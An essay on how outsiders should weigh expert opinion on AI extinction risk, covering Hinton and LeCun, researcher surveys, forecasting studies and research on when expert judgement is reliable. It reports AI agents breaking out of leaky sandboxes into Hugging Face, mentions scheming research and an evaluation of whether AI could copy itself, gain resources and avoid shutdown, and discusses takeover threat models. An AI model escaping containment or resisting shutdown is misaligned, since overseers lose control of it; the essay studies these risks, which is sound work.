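# Whose judgement to trust on AI risk: experts, academic consensus and outsiders

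## What is in dispute, and when is someone's opinion evidence?

Even leading researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether their field could cause a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technique behind today's AI systems. LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, seemed to him "not an unreasonable estimate", and that assuming a risk as low as 1% would be "very foolish". Both men are talking about what one may call the AI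 risk claim: that advanced AI could kill most people or permanently end human control of the future.

Someone without training in machine learning cannot check either of them. Both have won the prize, so it doesn't settle the matter. Reading the arguments helps less than a newcomer might hope, because any argument that convinces them has already failed to convince someone who knows far more and may have seen a flaw they missed.

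On most subjects people get round this by deference, which means moving their belief towards someone else's because of who holds it, without checking the reasons, as patients do with drug doses and passengers do with aircraft. An outsider, meaning someone without training or standing in the field regarded as the authority on a question, usually does well to defer. But deference doesn't help when the obvious people to defer to contradict each other, and it isn't clear that any field is the authority on whether AI could end human control of the future.

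### Three kinds of claim

Public statements about AI mix claims that require different kinds of knowledge. Some are about what present systems do, some about when much more capable systems will arrive, and some about whether those systems would be catastrophic.

LeCun made all three at one event in Seoul on 12 October 2026. As the Korean journalist 박 reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026), he said that present AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that outside mathematics and software it mostly reproduces knowledge people already have. He said that AI will improve gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and take over. He also called an AI takeover science fiction, and said that under proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building a jet. Hinton took the opposing view on the same questions when he briefed members of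 the US Congress in September. According to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, he said that AI is now designing better AI, that many researchers expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in "only a few years", and that it will get out of control unless people act.

AI researchers develop their expertise on claims about present systems, where they soon find out if they are wrong. A researcher who expects a change in training to lower a model's error rate can often test this within days or weeks, and runs many such tests over a career.

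A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive depends on investment, chip supply, ideas nobody has had yet and what counts as arrival, and the forecaster may wait decades to find out whether it was right. Hinton told Congress that predictions had fallen from 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, and now stand at a few. Some of that fall may only reflect the passage of time. The rest is a revision. Either researchers responded sensibly to new evidence, or their earlier dates were never reliable and the new ones may not be either. A listener can't tell which explanation is right from the researchers' skill at building the systems.

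There are no past cases by which to judge the claim about catastrophe. "We've never created beings that may soon be smarter than us," Hinton told the BBC. Judging the claim also requires several kinds of knowledge. Hinton thinks that an advanced system could do great damage merely by talking to people, or by helping to design biological viruses, and that the task is to design it "so that it won't want to". Expertise in machine learning bears directly on that design problem, but it helps much less in judging how hard it is to release a pathogen, or whether governments and companies would react to a warning sign in time.

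In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the "sandboxes", the sealed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. He called such incidents totally preventable. Hinton called the breach a "little Chernobyl". Neither man disputes that the agents got out, but they disagree about what the escape implies for stronger systems under human management, and a better understanding of July's agents would not by itself settle that disagreement.

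Technical skill is worth something outside its own field. Someone who understands how training shapes a system's behaviour surely starts ahead of someone who doesn't. But a prize for deep learning isn't enough to show that the winner's skill carries over to other questions, which needs a separate argument.

Setting aside harm from less capable systems, the chance of catastrophe is the chance that very capable AI arrives multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. Two people can therefore give the same overall estimate but disagree about both parts. Someone who gives arrival by some date 20% and catastrophe after arrival 50% ends up at 10%, as does someone who is certain of arrival and puts catastrophe at 10%. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, an essay by a doctoral researcher who studies these risks, estimates the two parts separately. The researcher's summary is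 "I really don't know", and the ranges given are wide: 5% to 95% for AI at or above human level on tasks such as strategic planning and scientific research within 10 to 40 years, and 0.1% to 95% for permanent catastrophe if that happens. Multiplying the low ends and then the high ends gives an overall range of 0.005% to about 90%.

### Where expertise and consensus part

"Trust the experts" can mean trusting domain expertise or trusting academic consensus. Domain expertise is tested knowledge and skill in a field, such as building machine-learning systems. Academic consensus is the view that most qualified researchers in a field hold, as shown by surveys, reviews or official statements. Both lead to the same conclusion about the causes of climate change, but they may lead to different conclusions about AI risk, and then readers have to choose between them.

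The simplest reason the best-informed few might differ from the majority and be right is that the majority never studied the question. A researcher can spend a distinguished career on image recognition without working through the case for or against the AI risk claim. If most of the field is in that position, a survey of the field mainly records first impressions, even if every respondent is brilliant and honest. The doctoral researcher noticed something like this among well-known people on record with an opinion: it was often clear that they "haven't carefully considered the arguments they're (sometimes loudly) arguing against".

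People who already fear AI are more likely to go into AI safety research. Because of this selection effect, the specialists would lean towards alarm even if the arguments were weak. The essay raises this worry and adds that the work itself may also bias them. It also notes that safety researchers disagree with each other a lot, so a reader who decides to trust them still has to choose which of them to believe.

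That leaves a choice between a large group that may not have examined the arguments and a small group that may have examined them because of what it expected to find. An alternative is to count only those researchers, on either side, who show that they understand the case against their own position. The essay leans towards this option. But somebody has to judge who understands the opposing case, and for an outsider that is close to judging the arguments themselves.

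### Five standards

A person who must form a view anyway has roughly five policies to choose from.

1. Follow the academic consensus. This asks least of the outsider and guards against falling for an eloquent crank. It depends on there being a consensus, and on the people who make it up having looked at the question.
2. Follow the domain experts, even where they are a minority. Here knowledge counts for more than numbers, and everything turns on which domain is the relevant one.
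3. Follow people with forecasting records. The best known are superforecasters, people whom tournament organisers picked out for high accuracy on short-range questions. They need not know much about AI. The hope is that good judgement about uncertain events is a general skill, and that it still works over decades.
4. Judge the arguments oneself. This avoids having to choose a guide, at the price of relying on a reasoner who may lack the background to spot a bad step.
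5. Mix these, for example by starting from the forecasters' figure and moving away from it only when a specialist's argument survives the replies of other specialists.

Anyone who follows the fourth policy also has to choose between an inside view and an outside view. Taking the inside view means judging a case by its own details. For AI, these would be how engineers train the systems, what goals the training might produce and what safeguards could catch. Taking the outside view means judging a case by how similar cases have turned out. One comparison is with past predictions of the end of the world, which have been frequent and so far always wrong. Another is with what tended to happen when a more capable group met a less capable one, which gives a much darker answer. The outside view therefore still requires judgement about which comparison to use. Writers on AI risk also use "inside view"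 more loosely, for whatever a person thinks before considering anyone else's opinion, and the doctoral researcher uses it in that sense.

The essay argues against relying on that private view by appealing to epistemic modesty, the policy of giving one's own reasoning no more weight than that of others who are equally well placed. One reason is that many people who are at least as clever as the author, and who have thought about AI for longer, disagree. Another is that the author's view keeps changing with whatever they read last, which is a reason to doubt their current view. An argument about AI itself will therefore rarely persuade the author unless it comes with an explanation of why opposing experts have failed to consider it.

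A standard that gave sensible answers only about AI would look as if it had been designed to give them, so it is fair to test each standard on an unrelated claim too. One such claim is that doctors may some day revive people who were preserved at very low temperature after legal death (cryonics).

### What an opinion is worth

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, objected to Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of disaster. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, as Scribner reported in *Enough predictions* (2026). Hinton more or less agrees. He had told CNN in August that estimates like his are a "wild guess". In Kronen Zeitung's *KI-Pionier* (2026) he places himself between deniers at zero and doomers at 99%, and grants that his figure has no real statistical basis and serves to signal a serious possibility. (Even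 the event varies in the retelling. Scribner's wording is "societal collapse"; the BBC's question was about killing all humans.)

An opinion can be evidence without resting on a calculation. A farmer's hunch about rain has no model behind it, but it is still worth heeding if she has such hunches more often before wet days than before dry ones. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

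Suppose a listener starts by giving some danger a 10% chance of being real. A guide warns of it 60% of the time if it is real and 20% of the time if it is not, so the likelihood ratio of a warning is 60 divided by 20, or 3. In 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 100, and the guide warns in 60 of those. There is no danger in the other 900, and the guide warns in 180 of those. So 60 of the 240 warnings are right, and a listener who hears one should raise their estimate of the danger from 10% to 25%.

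Odds give the same answer faster:

odds after the warning = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds before the warning were 1 to 9. Tripling them gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%. Most of this guide's warnings are still false alarms, but they are useful because each one raises the listener's estimate from 10% to 25%. For a grave danger, that could well change what is worth doing about it.

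If the guide's warnings are evidence of danger, the guide's reassurance must be evidence against it. The guide gives no warning in 760 situations, and 40 of those are dangerous, so hearing no warning lowers the belief that there is danger from 10% to about 5%.

If the ratio is exactly 1, the guide warns equally often whether or not the danger is real, and the belief stays at 10%, however famous or sincere the guide is. The ratio is also 1 for anyone who would sound the alarm, or say "no cause for concern", whatever the facts. People who accuse someone of bias are often claiming this. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and a critic could bring a similar charge against anyone whose company sells AI or the chips it runs on. If such a charge is true, it pulls the ratio towards 1, which makes the opinion weaker evidence but doesn't show that it is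 false.

If the ratio is below 1, the guide warns more often when there is no danger than when there is. With the figures swapped, the guide warns 20% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it is not. The ratio is then one third, so a warning should lower the belief from 10% to about 3.6%, and reassurance should raise it to about 18%. A listener who knew the guide's judgement was like this would do best to move away from whatever the guide said. The arithmetic allows for such guides but doesn't establish whether any exist.

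Ratios multiply when guides reach their opinions independently. Two independent warnings, each with a ratio of 3, raise odds of 1 to 9 (10%) to even odds (50%). If the second guide merely repeats the first, the belief stays at 25%, however many others repeat it too. The doctoral researcher reasons the same way without doing the calculation. Hearing that someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known thinker and a prominent voice of alarm, would hardly change the researcher's mind, because close associates tend to agree anyway. A concession from an opponent counts for more, since people seldom grant a point against their own side without some reason. The researcher thinks many sceptics of AI risk do grant much of the substance of the case, and this is a large part of why the ranges in the essay have high upper ends.

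The 60% and 20% figures are only illustrative, and nobody can measure the real ones directly. Huang said of AI doomers that "their track record is horrible", but nobody would survive to see a correct prediction of extinction, so their record can only consist of smaller predictions. To estimate the actual ratio for Hinton or LeCun, someone would have to look at how accurate their judgement has been on other questions, and then argue that those questions resemble this one.

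## Who counts as an expert on AI risk, and do the experts agree?

A listener who can't choose between Hinton and LeCun will naturally ask what other experts think. For vaccines or bridges, it is fairly clear who the experts are, because a profession trains them and checks their answers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Timelines: Where the Arguments, and the "Experts," Stand* (2021) that no such profession exists for forecasting transformative AI. AI researchers mostly build systems, and few study when those systems might transform the world. There was therefore no expert consensus to support or contradict his own forecasts. He contrasted this with climate change, where a large field studies the question the public is asking.

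Karnofsky was writing about when AI will arrive, but his argument looks even stronger for the AI risk claim, which draws on more kinds of knowledge. At least four groups know something relevant: machine-learning researchers, AI safety researchers, forecasters, and scholars of risk, economics or policy.

### What each group knows and lacks

Machine-learning researchers know how training works and where it tends to go wrong. Many of them know much less about the case for catastrophe, and Severin Field's survey found that some of its basic concepts were new to a good number of them. Academics can speak freely, but they often can't see inside the strongest systems. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which is far beyond a university department. Researchers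 at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind are closer to those systems, but the companies have tightened control over what their staff may publish. One former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who comb through papers for unflattering implications.

AI safety researchers ought to be the obvious people to ask, since they study the risk itself, but their field grew up largely outside the institutions that outsiders use to judge expertise. Transformer, a publication about AI, traces modern alignment research (the attempt to make AI act according to human values) to Yudkowsky's writings. Until recently, most academics dismissed the people worried about existential risk as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Those people instead found work at AI companies and non-profits, set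 up their own training programmes, and published on preprint servers and LessWrong, an online forum.

This let them work on a problem that universities thought disreputable, and work fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Donors also supplied money that federal agencies were reluctant to give.

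Safety researchers outside academia lost the scrutiny of strangers. A small circle of funders with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, pays for much of the work, and many of the researchers are one another's friends, housemates or partners. When Krueger asked them why they did not publish in the usual venues, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from safety research rediscover existing methods. One group of scientists has warned that research on "scheming" by AI systems could repeat the mistakes of ape-language research 50 years ago, when people who hoped for a result read too much into the animals' behaviour.

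Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also one of the field's largest donors. The criticism is a little more credible because it comes from a publication that shares a major funder with the field. It doesn't show that the safety researchers are wrong. But outsiders who can't check a paper normally rely on unfriendly experts to try, and that happens less often in this field.

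Forecasters are practised at putting numbers on uncertain events and checking those numbers afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public for measurable predictions about AI and later scores them, as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* explains. Forecasters often know little about AI itself, and their track records cover only short-range questions. Still, nobody can have a track record on artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it arrives, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the methods in use, points out that AI experts have none either.

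Scholars of risk, economics and policy know how institutions fail, how quickly firms adopt inventions and which rules people obey, but many of them rely on others for the technical premises. The largest recent attempt to pool all these kinds of knowledge is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which participants rate each risk anonymously, see their peers' reasoning and then revise their ratings. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel included AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists from 37 countries, and went through three rounds in late 2025. The panel judged catastrophic harm by 2030 more than 10% likely for 18 of 24 kinds of risk.

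That figure is similar to Hinton's but refers to a different event. The panel counted as a catastrophe anything that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A wave of AI-assisted fraud could qualify through financial losses alone, so someone could accept all the panel's estimates and still think extinction nearly impossible.

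### What machine-learning researchers told AI Impacts

The biggest body of evidence on the AI risk claim itself is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, says that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI research venues. AI Impacts received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

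The question that made headlines covers more than extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the 2023 wording, which asks how probable it is that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in the 2024 round, and the mean was 16.2% in 2023 and 18.3% in 2024.

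Researchers' median estimate doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, but their views may have changed much less. The mean rose by only about two points, and people asked for a probability like this tend to pick round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median that far. The spread is more informative than either average. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10% or more, including 26% who put it at 25% or more, and the rest put it below 10%.

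Nine in ten of the people invited did not respond. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results exaggerate how worried researchers are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility of an alarmist bias when the 2023 figures came out. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written before the latest results, the survey's lead replied to critics that misunderstandings had led people to underrate its methods. In 2023 the team found that most of the groups it could compare responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the characteristics the team could observe, but it doesn't show what non-respondents think about extinction.

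If researchers who are concerned about the risk are more likely to reply, the surveys overstate concern in the field. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, worked through an example in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the 2023 round. If concerned researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest, the 40% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of a permanent catastrophe would represent only about 20% of the field. The same calculation for the 2024 round reduces 51% to roughly 26%, so about a quarter of the people who publish at the main conferences would still give at least a 10% chance. Threefold is a severe assumption, and nobody has measured the real figure.

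AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it sampled from. It is hard to say whether including them would raise the figures without a proper survey of their staff.

There is a bigger problem with the dates. AI Impacts asked some questions about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asked other questions about the point at which machines could fully automate every occupation. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, thought each had an even chance of happening.

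| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

It is strange that the right-hand dates are later than the left-hand ones, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though the differing definitions and the way the questions are asked may account for some of it. Respondents might think of tasks as technical puzzles, but think of whole professions as including licences, customers and trust.

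Whatever the cause, a slight change of wording shifts the answer by half a century. Someone with a considered view of when AI will surpass people would not be swayed so easily, so most respondents probably have no such view and form an answer only when asked. The narrowing gap may mean they have begun to think harder about the question. The extinction question is at least as hard, and the same pool of people answered it. Their answer of 10% is decent evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence that the chance is closer to 10% than to 2% or 30%.

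### How the number changes with the people asked

Other groups have given much higher answers to similar questions. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential-risk communities gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, two and a half times the figure from the conference authors. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that attendees at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median answer in the 40–60% band before anyone had spoken. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most, and the organisers list self-selection among the likely reasons for the difference.

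Interviews with insiders have the same problem. In September 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published conversations with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at no less than 10%, a figure he finds absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented. Mary Phuong of DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary.

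As far as anyone can tell, the respondents gave these estimates sincerely. But an outsider can get almost any median from 10% to 50% by choosing which group to poll, and the forecasters' estimates, discussed below, extend the range well below 10%.

### What experts sign, and who refuses

Collective statements seem to offer an alternative to surveys, because their signatories, many of them eminent, all endorse a specific sentence. In mid-2023 the heads of the main AI companies joined Hinton, Bengio and many other researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind among the signatories.

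The sentence is short enough for people with very different beliefs to sign. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% can accept it as readily as someone who thinks it is 50%, since even 1% would be ample reason to make preventing extinction a priority. The statement therefore shows that a concern once confined to the fringe had become respectable, but it is almost no evidence of how large the risk is.

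The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, is more like a scientific review. Its first edition, published in January 2025, reported that expert opinion on a loss of control over AI varied greatly. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and some gave it a modest chance but considered it serious enough to need attention. Because the report is an official review of the field, this is close to a formal finding that there was no consensus on the size of the risk at the time.

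By the summer of 2026 the demands had become more specific. In the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies asked for an international framework that could slow the most advanced AI if the risks grew beyond human oversight, as Hsiao reported in *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (2026). Alarm grew in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused his former employers of gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic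 researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

Warnings from people who work at AI companies may deserve more weight than usual, because staff who hold shares in a company lose money if governments slow it down. Transformer describes a less flattering interpretation, "safety-washing", in which executives warn that AI could be catastrophic, present themselves as the responsible builders, and so turn the danger into a reason for going faster. That suspicion applies more to chief executives than to researchers who resign.

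A more basic limitation is that letters don't show what share of the companies' staff agree. The Los Angeles Times reported Coxon's claim that AI's builders sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before about 2030, and Hubinger also wrote of what "we" believe. More than 1,100 signatures show that there are many such people, but signing a request for a means of slowing down doesn't commit anyone to Hubinger's number.

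The best-known dissenters disagree for different reasons. LeCun expects gradual progress and sound engineering. He also argues from history that every technical breakthrough brings countermeasures, so an AI that tries to manipulate people will have to get past their own AI assistants. He expects these assistants to be at least as clever as the manipulative AI and to act like a spam filter.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that large language models are unreliable and unlikely to lead to general intelligence by themselves. Although this makes him sceptical that superintelligence is imminent, he argued in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023) that mediocre AI in wide use could do serious damage whether or not superintelligence is near. He also signed that year's call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Whether he counts as a sceptic about AI risk therefore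 depends on which risk is meant.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the idea of a sudden superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity. They expect its effects to take decades because organisations are slow to adopt even very capable tools, and they think people can keep control by familiar means such as auditing and monitoring. They had already argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that estimates of extinction rest on neither comparable past cases nor an established theory, and so are intuitions expressed as numbers. The 56-year gap in the AI Impacts dates supports this last point, but it doesn't favour low estimates over high ones.

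### What the disagreement is about

If the two sides disagreed because they valued different things, more knowledge would not bring them together and an outsider would have little reason to defer to either. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested whether this was so using interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. They had a group of language models break down what guests said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises, and label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value. The models then compared optimists with pessimists and looked for the root disagreements, the ones that would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

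The podcast contained 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones. When the models paired these across speakers, 82% of the pairs directly contradicted each other, compared with 37% in the debate about jobs, so the two sides were mostly addressing the same questions. Beliefs about what causes what made up 40% of the root disagreements and forecasts another 26%, both well above their share of the premises. Values made up 11% of the root disagreements and facts 19%, although facts were 39% of the premises.

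LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agreed about what AI could do at the time. They disagree about how quickly AI capabilities will arrive and whether humanity could survive AI's first serious failure. Yampolskiy compares a guarantee of permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to run without a single bug for a century or more while modifying itself. He adds that a catastrophe of this kind allows no second attempt. LeCun's countermeasures assume that there is time to respond and that mistakes are recoverable.

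The results call for some caution because one interviewer chose all the guests and language models did the sorting, although two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 reasoning chains they checked. The method also counts a disagreement only when two speakers make incompatible claims about the same thing. Two speakers who cite different true facts would therefore appear to agree on the facts, even if their choice of facts divided them. The finding that values seldom separated the two sides looks more reliable, because the models also tried to reconstruct the values that speakers often leave unstated.

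People who never meet can easily keep disagreeing about causes, so the FRI brought opponents together in an adversarial collaboration, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The 22 participants were split evenly between the "concerned", all specialists in the field, and sceptics, mostly superforecasters. Over several months they read background material, argued with each other and tried to identify near-term events that would change their minds.

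By the end of the discussion, the concerned group's median for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, more than 150 times the sceptics' median of 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other, even though the discussion was about as careful as any that anyone has arranged. The participants also did not expect events to settle the disagreement soon. One of the best near-term tests they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

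The two groups were much closer on the distant future. Asked about the next thousand years, and about a broader set of outcomes that included extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, the concerned group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%. Many of the sceptics, then, thought disaster from AI was a real possibility but would take far longer. The podcast analysis also found that speed was one of the main points of disagreement. Because the study had only 22 participants, and their professions and opinions were so closely aligned, it can't show whether specialists and forecasters in general would split this way. But it does make it hard to believe that the disagreement lasts only because the two sides haven't heard each other's arguments.

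### Which propositions have a consensus

Machine-learning researchers agree most about the danger of misinformation. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, as Portfolio reports, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, 77% in the large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% in a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main worry. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

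There is broad support for more safety research. In the AI Impacts sample, 72% wanted more or much more. Christiano's threefold correction would lower that to about 46%, but the assumption behind it is harsher here, since people have many reasons to want safe AI besides preventing extinction. The sceptics' positions also imply a need for safety research. LeCun's confidence depends on proper safety standards, and Narayanan and Kapoor want auditing and monitoring, all of which have to be developed. These sceptics would no doubt fund different work than Yampolskiy would.

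Researchers don't agree on how fast AI development should go. When AI Impacts asked them which global pace would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than now, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. An October 2026 poll by the publication Cybernews suggests that researchers still disagree after the summer's incidents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% of the 103 researchers polled wanted to slow the most advanced systems. About 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% ruled it out. The sample is small and "major risk" could mean many things, but only a minority of people who publish in the field seem to dismiss the risk outright.

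Experts do not agree on the size of the risk. Their median estimates range from 0.12% among FRI's sceptics, through 10% among conference authors, to 25% among leaders of the safety community. Anyone who wants to trust the experts on this number still has to decide which ones, and that choice can change the estimate by a factor of about 200.

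## When is expert judgement reliable, and does AI risk meet the conditions?

An outsider who relies on the surveys has to compare people, such as prizewinners, safety researchers and forecasters. Psychologists who study expertise also compare tasks, because the same person can be excellent at one kind of judgement and no better than a layperson at another.

### Tasks that experts do well and badly

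Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, concluded that two groups of researchers disagreed about how good experts are because they had studied different fields. Decision researchers, who thought poorly of experts, had mostly studied fields that deal with behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while cognitive researchers, who thought highly of them, had mostly studied fields whose subject matter is stable, such as physics.

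Shanteau found skill in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts, among others. He found poor performance in experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they did some parts of their jobs well and others badly. Experts tended to do well on tasks that were predictable and repetitive, that concerned things more than people's behaviour, and where they soon learned whether they had been right. Livestock judges, for example, find out more often than court judges when they are wrong.

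Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached similar conditions from opposite starting points in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had spent his career among people whose intuitions were reliable. Researchers in his tradition had studied neonatal intensive care nurses who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but they identified the signs when the researchers took them through particular cases. Some of these signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Kahneman had started out assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and had felt sure he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing about how candidates performed, but he remained just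 as sure about each new candidate.

Kahneman and Klein don't trust an expert's confidence as a guide, because a good hunch and a worthless one can feel the same to the person who has it. They ask whether the environment is regular enough for visible signs to predict later outcomes, and whether the expert has had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players lose some hands that they played well, but good play wins more often, so people can learn it. By this standard, neither LeCun's calm nor Hinton's remark that a 1% estimate would be "very foolish" is evidence that his judgement is reliable.

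Everyday weather forecasting meets the conditions. Forecasters see similar patterns repeatedly and know by the next day whether it rained. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) reports that human forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate, better than those of a forecasting model then in operation and about as good as those of a statistical formula. Accuracy varied much less between forecasters than between tasks. Forecasters do worse with hail, for example. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals.

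Long-range political prediction fails the same conditions. In Philip Tetlock's long study, experienced specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task itself. In their example, the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how.

### The conditions applied to AI

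Claims about AI fall into the three kinds described earlier, and they meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Condition | What present systems do | When much more capable AI will arrive | Whether it would be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs that go reliably with outcomes | Mostly, for behaviour that researchers measure often | Some trends, which depend on investment and new ideas | Unknown for the systems, probably weak for the politics around them |
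| Quick, clear feedback | Days or weeks | Years or decades, with disputes over what counts as arrival | None until it is too late |
| Practice on similar cases | Many experiments in a career | A few forecasts in a career | No cases |

Judgements about present AI systems meet the conditions best, though unevenly. A researcher predicting how a change in training will affect a model's error rate is in much the same position as a forecaster predicting tomorrow's rain. Predicting rare behaviour is more like predicting hail, which forecasters get less chance to practise. Few researchers can have had much practice at judging whether a group of agents would break out of its test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Similarly, auditors are good at judging hard figures, such as the money that customers owe a firm, but may be much worse at judging signs of fraud.

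Success at short-range questions may mislead experts about when superintelligence will arrive. Kahneman and Klein describe finance professionals and intelligence analysts who know a great deal about a company or a conflict. They get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, which makes them confident, but feedback on their long-term judgements is late, sparse and ambiguous. AI researchers who forecast superintelligence are in a similar position, which may be why the dates in the AI Impacts survey changed so much when the question was reworded.

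When judging catastrophic risks, it helps to separate whether the environment is regular from whether experts have had practice in it. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost some of their heat shielding. The building still obeys the laws of physics, but the firefighters have never met such a fire and can't tell what it will do. Advanced AI systems might likewise be regular enough for someone to understand eventually, though nobody has had the practice. Predicting how governments and rival companies would react is closer to long-range political forecasting, where more practice might not help.

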